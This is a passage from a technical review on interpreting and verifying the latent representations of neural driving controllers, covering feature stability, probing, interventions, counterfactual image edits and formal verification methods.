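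Features also change with the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds falls as the number of features grows. They also note that a larger SAE may replace one feature with several more specific ones. The several GTRS features for a car ahead could be an example. Motzkus and Bernhard have SAEs of different sizes, so they could check which of these features appear at every size.

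A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well even if its features are not reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an SAE reconstructed the activations of the language model Gemma 2 almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features must eventually agree as the data grow, but the proof assumes that the best solution is unique, which remains in doubt.

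These percentages may not carry over to driving. The SAEs in the two driving studies are far smaller, with 256 and 384 features, which should make them more stable. But both use the top-k design, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable than an older design that penalises total activity. Stability also falls as k rises, and the SAE for GTRS lets a quarter of its features be active at once. Sparsity does less to single out particular axes when more features can be active.

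Several groups have tried to make features more reproducible. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which leaves features less free to rotate during training, and reports more agreement between seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code for each activation. This method recovered the true directions almost perfectly on artificial data, and its dictionaries were more consistent than those of existing SAEs on real vision and language models. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Any of these methods could be applied to a driving planner.

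Another response is to name groups of directions instead of single ones. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering* (2026), a study of large models that control robots, uses block-sparse featurizers, which replace each feature with a block of several directions that switch on and off together. For instance, one block can represent the position of a robot's gripper, whereas an SAE would need many features, each for a different part of the range. The directions inside a block can rotate freely without changing the reconstruction, so the name applies to the block as a whole.

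### Three driving world models and 300 labelled scenes

Tao, Liu and colleagues applied such blocks to driving in November 2026. They studied three driving world models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which both predict the scene and plan the car's path. For each of three layers in each model, they trained three types of SAE with 4,096 features and four types of block dictionary with 1,024 blocks. Each SAE or block dictionary could use 64 features or blocks to describe one patch of the scene. A block normally holds four numbers, so the block dictionaries could use up to four times as many numbers per patch as the SAEs.

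To test what the features and blocks stand for, the researchers labelled 300 front-camera images from 50 drives in four cities. The labels come mostly from maps and other perception networks, and people reviewed only a selection, so some are probably wrong. The benchmark has eleven tasks:

- Four tasks test whether a single feature or block is active where the image shows a car, a large vehicle, the road or a traffic light.
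- Five tasks concern relations, such as whether a vehicle is ahead or in the same lane.
- Two tasks concern states: whether a light is red or green, and whether a car is moving.

The table shows results for dictionaries trained on the larger of two datasets, averaged over the nine layers. The localisation score covers the first four tasks, and the overall score covers all eleven. Both run from 0 to 1.

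| Dictionary | Variance explained | Localisation score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 68.0% | 0.238 | 0.540 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 66.8% | 0.337 | 0.567 |
| Archetypal SAE | 63.8% | 0.213 | 0.537 |
| Vanilla blocks | 75.1% | 0.329 | 0.577 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 74.4% | 0.331 | 0.587 |
| Spatial blocks | 75.5% | 0.348 | 0.589 |
| Spatial blocks, mixed sizes | 74.7% | 0.337 | 0.582 |

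The Matryoshka SAE, whose smaller subsets of features must also reconstruct the activations, explained slightly less variance than the standard SAE but was much better at locating objects. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features match concepts in the scene. Reconstruction and concept matching are still related, though, since the block dictionaries did well on both.

The overall scores make individual features look more meaningful than they are. In the seven tasks on relations and states, a linear classifier predicts the answer from the whole reconstruction, so these tasks don't test whether any one feature has a meaning. Guessing would also score about 0.5 on six of them. The localisation tasks test single units, and performance varied widely between concepts. With the smaller training set, the best spatial blocks scored 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for large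 vehicles and 0.05 for traffic lights. Traffic lights cover few pixels, which makes the test harsh, but a score of 0.05 is still weak evidence for labelling a block "traffic light".

Tao and colleagues then tried to prevent simulated crashes by changing blocks in SimWAM. In one scene, they added a direction within block 460 of layer 15, the block that best located cars in that layer. The planned path approached a box truck more slowly and no longer hit it. In another scene, they removed block 952 of layer 7, which ranked third for locating roads, and the path avoided a delivery truck. Both interventions worked in three runs with different random noise.

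The first change was 10.3 times the size of the layer's original activations, and the second was 2.5 times. Removing a block can change the activations by more than their total size because the contributions of different blocks partly cancel. Activations this far from normal may make the model behave in ways that reveal little about how it usually drives.

The researchers had also fitted the direction in block 460, on a separate scene, to make the car slow down, so the slowdown it caused is weak evidence that the block represents cars. Three random directions within the block failed to prevent the crash, so the choice of direction mattered. But the fitted direction also worked when the researchers applied it only outside the truck's part of the image, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that the intervention made the planner detect the truck. For block 952, one of three random rotations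 also prevented the crash.

These two interventions were the showcase examples from a wider search over 16 simulated crashes, eight from SimWAM and eight from DriveLaW. For each crash, the researchers tried various interventions and kept the best one. That intervention prevented an at-fault collision in all three runs for 11 crashes, and for six of those it also passed every other driving check. All 16 crashes came from scenes used to train the dictionaries, and the tests had the usual limits of NAVSIM's four-second plans.

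Better evidence for the names comes from measuring the blocks' activity without changing it. In 122 other scenes, block 460 was less active when more of the lane ahead was free of vehicles (rank correlation −0.69), and block 952 was more active (0.64). After the researchers adjusted for differences between drives and for how much of each image was lane, road or vehicle, the correlations shrank to −0.30 and 0.45 but remained statistically significant. One would expect the negative correlation from a vehicle block and the positive one from a road block. However, all the main dictionaries used the same random seed, so the study doesn't show whether a different seed would produce either block again.

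### Retraining the controller and matching its latents

The direct way to settle the matter is to train the same controller several times and check whether the same latents return. For VAE-NCP, the test could go as follows:

1. Train ten copies on the same recordings with the same wiring but different random seeds, and leave out any latent variables that have collapsed into noise.
2. Run all the copies on the same new frames and record the mean μ of every latent variable.
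3. For each pair of copies, correlate every variable in one with every variable in the other, ignoring the sign, and find the best one-to-one pairing.
4. Use linear regression to predict each variable in one copy from all the variables in the other.
5. Rotate one copy's code at random and match it with the original, to see what arbitrary axes would score. With 32 uncorrelated variables, the typical best match would be roughly 0.4.

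| Best single match | Prediction from all variables | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | The variables have stable meanings |
| Weak | Strong | The copies hold the same information on different axes |
| Weak | Weak | The copies hold different information, or arrange it in a nonlinear way |

The two-latent example falls into the second row because its single matches are 0.71 and its prediction is perfect. In that case, engineers should name directions or subspaces instead of variables. If the matches are strong, matched variables should also have similar effects on steering when researchers shift them by the same share of their normal range. Repeating the test with newly drawn wiring would show how much the axes depend on the controller.

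A first version might need no new training. Bairouk and colleagues already trained ten copies of VAE-NCP on slightly different data as part of their tenfold procedure. If they kept the weights, they could match the latents across these copies. A strong match would be especially convincing because the training data differed. If the match were weak, they would need to repeat the comparison with copies trained on identical data.

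For a large planner, researchers should first freeze the planner and train several SAEs on it, then repeat this with a retrained planner. Feature directions can be meaningfully compared only between SAEs trained on the same planner, because retraining may rearrange the whole activation space. To compare features across planners, researchers would have to run the same frames through each planner and compare which frames activate each feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) offers a simple filter for such comparisons that discards features that collapsed during training.

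*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, used two further safeguards. It compared its matches with those between random dictionaries of the same size, and it recorded the predictions and thresholds for testing its main claims before training the networks for the final test. A driving study should also choose its threshold in advance, since cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9 could lead to opposite conclusions about variable 2.

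## Does changing a latent variable show what the controller relies on?

Suppose ten retrained copies of a controller each developed a latent variable that rises when a pedestrian is ahead. The name "pedestrian" would then have a stable meaning, but the car might still brake for some other reason. An engineer who claims that the controller relies on this variable has to establish three separate facts, and each needs its own kind of test:

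- The variable contains information about pedestrians. A probe can show this.
- The controller uses that information to compute its output. Showing this takes a perturbation.
- That use makes the car stop on the road. Only a closed-loop test can show this.

### A controller that copies the brake light

A network can imitate a driver almost perfectly without learning why the driver acts. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. Researchers call this error causal confusion. A second network of the same design learns from the same images with the dashboard covered, and it drives well.

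Ordinary testing would miss this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the recording has 10 frames a second, the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute, and the light responds one frame late. A controller that copies the light is then wrong on only two frames out of 600, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.7% of the time. But when it drives by itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only if the controller brakes, and the controller brakes only if the light is on.

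| Test of this controller | Likely result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe for pedestrians on its latents | May succeed | The latents contain the pedestrian |
| Raise the pedestrian variable | Output stays the same | The controller ignores the pedestrian |
| Raise the brake-light variable | Output changes to braking | The controller uses the light |
| Let it drive towards a pedestrian | Car does not stop | Relying on the light causes a crash |

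The perturbations work well here because the controller uses a single variable. If a controller brakes whenever either of two variables is high, and both are high in a scene with a pedestrian, it still brakes when the engineer lowers only one, although it depends on both. An unchanged output is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one, unless the engineer also perturbs variables in groups.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same error in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with this added input predicted held-out demonstrations better than the network without it, but scored fewer points when it played. They also reproduced earlier results from a driving simulation in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower error on held-out drives than one that did not (0.834 against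 0.989), but it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Collision figures varied widely, so the distance result is more reliable.

Researchers have not found an easy general remedy. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of the problem. In the inertia problem, a controller that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a controller that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. Each form has so far needed either its own remedy or the laborious general one, which is to ask an expert for the right action while the network drives.

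### Planning from the car's own motion

The best-known shortcut in end-to-end driving also involves the car's speed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network that receives only the car's speed, acceleration, rotation and route command, with no images. They tested it in open loop on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Its planned paths were an average of 0.35 m from the human driver's. UniAD and VAD, two planners that use cameras as well as the car's motion, averaged 0.46 m and 0.37 m. Without the motion data, their averages rose to 1.03 m and 1.25 m, worse than the 0.83 m for a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

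The main reason is that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and its current speed and direction then nearly determine its next three seconds. Li and colleagues added a measure of how often planned paths cross the edge of the road. The network without cameras did worse on it, with 2.9% of its paths crossing the edge, compared with 1.6% for UniAD.

They then perturbed VAD's inputs one at a time.

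| Input to VAD | Distance from human path | Paths with a collision | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the car's own motion dominates the plan and that this sensitivity to speed is a safety risk. The results with blank images support the first claim, since VAD's plans became only 9 cm less accurate when it could no longer detect anything. The speed results are harder to interpret because a sensible planner given half the true speed would also plan a shorter path. The benchmark would count this as an error because it compares the plan with a drive at full speed.

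Blanking the images raised the collision rate by about 60% and the rate of crossing the road edge by half, so the images clearly mattered in some scenes. Averages over ordinary driving hide such scenes. If an engineer perturbed every latent variable of VAD and averaged the effects over nuScenes, speed would probably rank first and pedestrians near the bottom. A planner that brakes correctly for every pedestrian could produce the same ranking. To find out whether a controller relies on pedestrians, researchers need scenes where a pedestrian should change the plan.

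### Probing for the cars nearby

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined probes, internal interventions and closed-loop driving in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They examined a network trained to imitate recorded drivers, a network trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, an existing model that forecasts the paths of several vehicles together. None of these uses camera images. The two driving networks receive data on the car, up to 127 other vehicles and the map, so the study doesn't cover how a camera-based controller detects other vehicles.

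The probes predicted where a vehicle would be one, two, three and four seconds later. Jeon and colleagues divided the area within 50 m of the car in each direction into an 8 by 8 grid of 12.5 m cells, and a linear probe assigned the vehicle to one of the 64 cells. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw inputs. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it identifies, and averaged the scores over the cells.

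For the imitation network, the probe for the car's own future position scored above 50%, while the probe for other vehicles stayed below 10%. Both beat their baselines. The reinforcement learning network did better on other vehicles. With more training data, the imitation network got better at discounting distant vehicles but still did not clearly separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

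A low score does not prove that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a more complicated form than a linear probe can decode. Averaging over cells also gives rarely occupied cells as much weight as commonly occupied ones. The grid is also coarse, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. A traffic lane is about 3.5 m wide, so one cell can span more than three lanes, and the probe's output may be the same for a car that cuts in and one that stays in the next lane.

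#### Removing the other vehicles

Jeon and colleagues then ran the two driving networks in closed loop in 10,000 scenes and randomly removed some of the other vehicles. Both networks drove worse when no other vehicles were left, even though an emptier road should be easier. They went off the road more often and made less progress towards their goal. The effect shrank with more training data.

This is direct evidence that the presence of other vehicles affects how the networks drive, even when there are none to avoid. Jeon and colleagues call the dependence spurious and suspect that it arose because most training scenes contain several vehicles. If so, an empty road is an unfamiliar input, and the test doesn't show how much the networks depend on irrelevant vehicles in normal traffic. Removing only the vehicles that could not affect the car's path would test that better.

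#### The last second before a crash

They also compared the probe's predicted probability of a vehicle in each grid cell before collisions with its average over whole drives. In the imitation network, the signal was weak and spread out at 40, 30 and 20 steps before a crash, and became clearly concentrated near the car only in the last ten steps. The simulation runs at ten steps a second, so this leaves one second to react. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 2.5 seconds to stop. The reinforcement learning network showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely for a firm result.

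Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks respond to the critical vehicle too late. Their data fit this explanation, but they selected drives that ended in a crash, where a late response is most likely. If the signal rises just as late when the car avoids a crash, the delay can't explain the crashes. A vehicle about to hit the car must also be near it in the last second, so a probe on the raw inputs might show much the same rise. Comparing crashes with near misses, and each probe with its raw-input baseline, would test both possibilities.

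#### Changing what the network predicts

To test whether the networks use their predictions, Jeon and colleagues changed them from inside. An early layer stores 128 numbers for each vehicle. If g is this vector for one vehicle, and wₛ is the direction that the probe associates with a chosen cell s seconds ahead, the intervention is

g′ = g + α × (average of wₛ over the four time horizons),

where α sets the strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a probe in a later layer decodes the car's own planned positions. In some cases the researchers altered another vehicle's predicted path to see whether the plan would adapt. In others they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan would improve.

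| Network | Plan adapted to an altered prediction | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan changed as intended in slightly more than 60% of cases for each network. This suggests that information about other vehicles affects the plan, which a probe alone could not have shown. The strength of the effect is hard to judge without knowing how often a random change of the same size would have altered the plan. The paper shows interventions with random labels only in example pictures. In some of these the plan stayed the same, and in one it became a zigzag.

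The experiment also measured only the decoded plan. Jeon and colleagues write that corrected predictions reduce collisions "in the internal representations", but no car, real or simulated, drove with the changed activations. The coarse grid may hide some effects too. The imitation network's decoded plan changed route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15. A car has to go about 3 metres per second faster to move a full cell further in four seconds, so the probe could easily miss a moderate increase in speed.

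### Codes that no road produces

When researchers add a direction to a network's activations, or move one variable of a VAE, they can create a combination of values that no real scene would produce. Suppose one latent variable, a, stands for how close the car ahead is, and another, b, for how large its brake lights appear. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and because closer lights look larger, their correlation is 0.9. If the variables follow a normal distribution, one measure of how unusual a pair of values is, allowing for this correlation, is

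D² = (a² − 2 × 0.9ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²).

For an ordinary frame with a = 1.5 and b = 1.4, D² is about 2.3. Lowering a to −1.5 while holding b fixed raises D² to 42. Each value is still common on its own, but together they represent a distant car with very large brake lights, and fewer than one frame in a billion would have a combination this unusual.

The controller will still produce an output for this code, but since training never included anything like it, the output may be extreme for reasons unrelated to normal driving. The KL term discourages correlations between latent variables but doesn't guarantee that they disappear. Small steps such as ALP's reduce the risk, though they may be too small to reveal much. When De Haan and colleagues made larger changes, replacing variables of a Pong VAE with random draws from the prior, the digit on the screen sometimes became another digit and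 sometimes an unreadable shape.

A researcher could screen out many such codes by decoding each one into an image, re-encoding that image and checking whether the original code comes back. However, this check covers only what the decoder includes in the image.

Large areas contribute more to pixel error than small details do, so training on pixel error penalizes a decoder little for omitting a distant pedestrian. In a 78-by-200-pixel image with a 60-degree field of view, a person 50 m away covers only about 10 pixels. If such a person appears in only one frame in 1,000, omitting them adds almost nothing to the average error.

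The driving loss may still force the encoder to keep information about the pedestrian. Perturbing the variable that holds this information would then change the controller's output, while the decoded picture might show only a slightly darker kerb. An engineer comparing the two would conclude that the controller relies on the kerb.

### Editing the image instead of the code

Researchers can avoid unnatural codes inside the controller by changing the image and running the whole network on it. A counterfactual explanation is a small, realistic change to an image that reverses a model's decision. If a car stops at a junction, for instance, the explanation might be the same junction with a green light. To find one, researchers use a generator G, a separate network that turns a code z into an image. Starting from the code z₀ of the original image, they search for the z that minimises

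(how far the decision for G(z) is from the desired one) + λ × (distance between z and z₀),

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. This is also a latent perturbation, but in the generator's code instead of the controller's.

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to driving scenes with a generator that keeps the layout fixed and changes only the appearance of objects, such as the colour of a light. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a generator that represents objects separately, so the search can also move them. An engineer can restrict the search to one object to check, for example, whether changing only the yellow car would reverse the decision.

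Zemni and colleagues also tested whether such images help people understand a model that decides whether the car can move into the left lane. People who had seen the images correctly predicted the model's decisions on new scenes 70% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had seen no explanation. Of the 20 people who saw the images, 13 noticed a bias in the model that the researchers had not mentioned, while none of the 20 in the control group did. These results are encouraging, but giving people no explanation is a weak baseline. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, a plain grid of sorted images did almost as well as rows of generated ones. The model that Zemni and colleagues tested also classified driving decisions rather than controlling a car.

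Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that many different edits can reverse the same decision, so one generated image shows a possible reason and not necessarily the main one. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a network but mean nothing to a person. A generator makes such changes less likely by producing only plausible images, but it can't rule them out.

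Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. According to *MaskDiME* (2026), most of these methods change several things at once, so a viewer can't tell which change reversed the decision. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) warns that unnecessary details in the edited image can mislead people about what the model relies on.

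#### Taking the pedestrian out of the picture

A simpler method is to choose the edit in advance and measure the controller's response. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed a pedestrian near the car's path from real camera frames and ran six published planners on the original and edited frames. They checked the edits with a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in every original frame but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. For comparison, they also made a nighttime version of each frame in which the pedestrian was still visible.

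Each planner was tested on 246 scenes from Singapore, at the recorded speed and at two artificial speeds, 4 and 8 metres per second, for a total of 4,428 tests. In 787 of them, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would actually be. The planners should have reacted in these cases, but the visible pedestrian moved the path by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre in only 15 of them (1.9%). On a second set of frames, removing the pedestrian moved each planner's path less than half as far as the night effect did.

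The direction of the change mattered as much as its size. At the recorded speeds, the pedestrian clearly moved the plan in 121 tests. The clearance grew by at least half a metre in 43 of them and shrank by at least that much in 42. A score that measures only how far the output moves, such as ALP's impact score, would have treated both groups as showing equally strong reliance on the pedestrian.

However, some of the test conditions were artificial. Most of the recorded cars were standing still, so nearly all of the 787 cases come from tests where the speed given to the planner did not match the images. At the recorded speeds, only 53 cases needed a reaction, and one planner reacted properly once. Traces of the editing account for an estimated 5–17% of the effect of removal. Lighting also has some relevance to driving, since careful people slow down at night, although three of the planners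 planned to go faster. Yang and colleagues tested everything in open loop, so a planner that reacts half a second later would count as not reacting.

Even a perfect edit would show only that the controller uses something in the changed part of the image, not which latent variable carries the information. Comparing an edit with a direct change to the latents could identify the variable, but when Gagvani and colleagues tried this, the two agreed in direction only 61% of the time.

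### Matching a latent change to a change on the road

De Haan and colleagues came closest to a full test, though in Atari games. They encoded each frame with a VAE of 30 or 50 latent variables, then trained one policy while randomly hiding some of the variables and giving it a list of the hidden ones. Next, they ran the policy with different variables hidden and used linear regression to estimate how much each variable contributed to the score. They classed the variables that helped as causes and the rest as nuisances. In Pong and one other game, this method restored the score to the level of a policy that had never received the misleading information.

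This method tests a variable by its effect on closed-loop performance. It also avoids some of the problems with unnatural codes, because the policy was trained with some variables hidden. However, the VAE itself lowered the scores somewhat, and the method works best when each variable represents one thing. In a simple control task, mixing the inputs by rotating them lowered the reward from −140 to −165 when the researchers asked an expert for the right actions, and from −137 to −145 when they used the score. Most importantly, the method requires training a new policy, so it can't explain an existing one.

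For an existing controller, researchers could measure the latent change from road recordings instead of choosing a step size. They would record the same stretch of road twice at the same speed, once with a soft pedestrian dummy and once without, and encode both recordings. The difference between the two codes would be the change that the dummy produces. They could then swap single latent variables between the codes.

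Suppose the controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared with the dummy and not at all without it. Copying the "pedestrian" variable from the first recording into the second produces braking of 3, and copying the second recording's value into the first reduces braking from 6 to 4.5. The controller evidently uses this variable, but it also gets information about the dummy from other variables. Swapping randomly chosen variables would show how large a change in braking to expect by chance. A code with one swapped variable mixes two scenes, so the researchers should also swap larger groups and check that swapping the whole code reproduces the full response. For a recurrent controller, they would have to swap the values over a sequence of frames.

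The car then has to drive with the swap in place. With the dummy 20 m ahead and a speed of 10 m/s, weakening the braking from 6 to 4.5 m/s² lengthens the stopping distance from 8.3 m to 11.1 m, so the car still stops in time. At 15 m/s, the distance grows from 18.8 m to 25 m, and the car hits the dummy. These figures assume constant braking. In a real run, the dummy would grow larger in each image and other variables might compensate for the missing one. An open-loop test could not reveal that compensation.

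A simulator is the safest place to start because it can remove a pedestrian without changing anything else and repeat the drive hundreds of times. NVIDIA's networks learned to use their simulator's distortions to steer, so some runs would have to be repeated on a test track. Yang and colleagues already plan to use their own vehicle to record matching scenes with and without a pedestrian. If they also saved the planners' activations, they would have the data for the latent-variable half of the test.

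## Can explanations of latents serve as safety evidence?

Suppose engineers run the test with the soft dummy and find a latent variable that makes the car brake for pedestrians. They can now explain one manoeuvre, but a safety assessor needs to know whether the car will brake for almost every pedestrian it meets, and whether it will still do so after the next software update.

An explanation of a latent could go into the car's safety case if it meets the same demands as the rest of the evidence.

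### What a safety case asks of its evidence

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows what a complete safety case requires, using a small system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a network classifies the camera image to determine whether the object is a person. The safety case covers only rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It sets numerical limits for these conditions, including that the system miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. Engineers who had not helped develop the network led its final testing, on pedestrian figures that the developers had never used.

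A method that searches for hidden faults also needs a known detection rate, because without one an assessor can't tell how much a clean result should lower the estimated risk. For example, an assessor might think there is a 10% chance that a controller has a serious hidden fault, and engineers might then search its latents without finding one. If the search catches 90% of such faults, the assessor can lower the estimate to about 1%. If it catches 20%, the estimate falls only to about 8%.

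Evidence also has to remain valid after a software update or be easy to produce again. Names of latent variables are weak evidence in this respect because retraining can rearrange the variables. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2020 template by Ward and Habli for arguing that a machine-learning system is interpretable, and a 2022 method for tracing how a change to a learned component affects a safety argument. A safety case that relied on named latents would need both, since every name would need rechecking.

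### Replacing the camera with a generator

Formal verification aims to prove that a controller behaves safely for every input in a stated range, whereas testing only samples that range. The range is hard to state for camera images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to mathematically describe all the images a system might encounter on real roads.

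*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a second network to generate input images for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The controller takes images from a wing camera, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. The second network is the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained alongside a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables for everything else, such as which dashes of the centre line are visible. Connecting the generator to the controller makes a single network that maps these four numbers to a steering angle. A solver can bound the output of such a network over a range of inputs.

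The researchers divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. In one cell, for example, the aircraft is 4.00 to 4.17 m from the centre line and points 2.0 to 2.5 degrees away from it. The solver might find that, for any values of the latents, the steering angle lies between −5 and −3 degrees. By the paper's equations of motion, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second would then be 4.17 to 4.39 m from the line one second later, with a heading error between −3.0 and −0.5 degrees. Every cell that overlaps these ranges counts as reachable. If no chain of reachable cells leads off the runway, the starting cell is safe.

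Katz and colleagues proved in this way that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that it settles near the centre within 16 seconds if the heading error starts below 10 degrees.

Both proofs hold only for images the generator can produce. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 m of one runway, so the proofs may not cover a shadow or skid mark absent from those images. The researchers measured how far each training image lies from the nearest image the generator can produce. This is a sensible check, but it can't detect anything missing from the training images.

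### SEVIN's regions in latent space

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply a similar idea to steering a car, with a VAE in place of the GAN. Their method, SEVIN, works as follows:

1. A simulator's autopilot drives around a track while the software records grey images of 80 by 64 pixels and the steering commands.
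2. A VAE learns to compress each image into eight latent variables. Its prior is a weighted mixture of 16 normal distributions, p(z) = Σ sₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ), instead of a single one, which lets the codes form separate clusters.
3. The software groups the codes by steering command, for example from 0.1 to 0.4. Around the codes that lie within two standard deviations of a group's mean, it draws the smallest region with flat sides and no dents, called a convex polytope. It can enlarge the region by a small margin.
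4. The researchers join the decoder D to the controller F, which gives a network H(z) = F(D(z)) that turns a code directly into a steering command.
5. A solver called α,β-CROWN checks that the output of H stays within the group's range for every code in the region.

The solver replaces each bend in the network with straight lines that enclose it. If the input x to a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, lies between −1 and 3, the output can't exceed the line 0.75(x + 1). At x = 1 this gives a limit of 1.5, although the true output is 1. These gaps build up from layer to layer. When the final bounds are too loose to decide the question, the solver splits the problem, for instance into negative and positive values of x, and bounds each part separately.

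Parameshwaran and Wang checked two controllers against five properties. One controller is based on NVIDIA's design and the other on ResNet18, a standard image network. Two of the properties require the controller to steer to the correct side, and three require it to steer within a narrower range. They then repeated the checks with VAEs trained on both clean and altered images.

| Images | Properties proved, NVIDIA design | Properties proved, ResNet18 |
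|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness changed by up to 20% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness changed by up to 40% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness changed by up to 50% | – | 3 of 5 |
| Slight motion blur | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Moderate motion blur | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Strong motion blur | – | 5 of 5 |

Nearly every successful proof took less than a second, so an engineer could repeat SEVIN's checks in very little time after every update. Proving the two steering-side properties directly on the pixels took 7 to 11 times as long.

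#### Decoded images and camera images

The paper's central theorem is that the lowest output of F over all decoded images equals the lowest output of H over the region. This is true because both sides describe the same decoded images. The paper then restates the theorem as a result about the recorded images, which doesn't follow.

One of the paper's assumptions could close part of this gap. Suppose the controller's output for a camera image never differs by more than ε from its output for the decoded copy. If the solver proves that H stays between a + ε and b − ε over a region, then the controller's output stays between a and b for every camera image whose code lies in that region. With ε = 0.004, proving that H stays between 0.104 and 0.396 would guarantee an output between 0.1 and 0.4 for those images.

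Parameshwaran and Wang aim for an ε of about 1% of the controller's output, but they don't report the value they achieved. Even a good value measured on recorded frames would guarantee little about a new frame with a child in it, because the decoder could leave the child out, and the proof would then apply to an empty road.

#### The points between samples

A second gap is in the argument that the controller's commands are correct. The solver can show that the controller steers between 0.1 and 0.4 everywhere in a region, but this is reassuring only if the correct command at every point is in that range. The paper claims this in Lemma 2, reasoning that because each point is a weighted average of sampled codes whose correct commands are in the range, the point's correct command must be too.

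The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one latent variable encodes the sideways position of a parked van, with −1 for the left verge and 1 for the right. The car should drive straight on in both cases, so both codes belong to the "straight" group. Their average, 0, puts the van in the middle of the lane. The check would pass a controller that drives straight into the van and fail one that steers around it.

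The lemma assumes that the right action stays the same between known examples, which is much of what a safety case has to establish. On SEVIN's track, where the images contain little except lane markings, averages of similar bends probably require similar steering. The assumption becomes less plausible as the road gets busier.

The paper is unclear about what counts as the correct command. In the text, the commands are labels recorded in the simulator, but the formula defines each group by the controller's own output. If the software grouped the images by that output, a controller that always turned the wrong way could pass every check.

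A controller that takes latents as input, such as the VAE-NCP of Bairouk and colleagues, would make the decoder unnecessary. A solver could bound the 19-neuron controller's output over a region of codes, and the car could check on every frame whether the code lies inside that region. However, the encoder might give a road with a child on it the same code as an empty road. Because the controller has memory, the solver would also have to cover every state the 19 neurons can be in.

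### Latents with a physical meaning

SEVIN examines one frame at a time, so it can't show whether small errors add up as the car drives. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies a car in closed loop and also changes what the latents represent. In a GAN, a range of latent values doesn't correspond to any particular range of weather or light. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes this as a conflict between training, which encourages latents to produce varied images, and verification, which needs a tight set of images with a physical basis.

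Akinwande and colleagues train their image generator on simulated frames labelled with physical conditions such as the lighting. Each latent represents one of these conditions, so its meaning is fixed in advance. A range of latent values therefore corresponds to a range of conditions, and safety cases also use ranges of conditions to describe where a car may drive.

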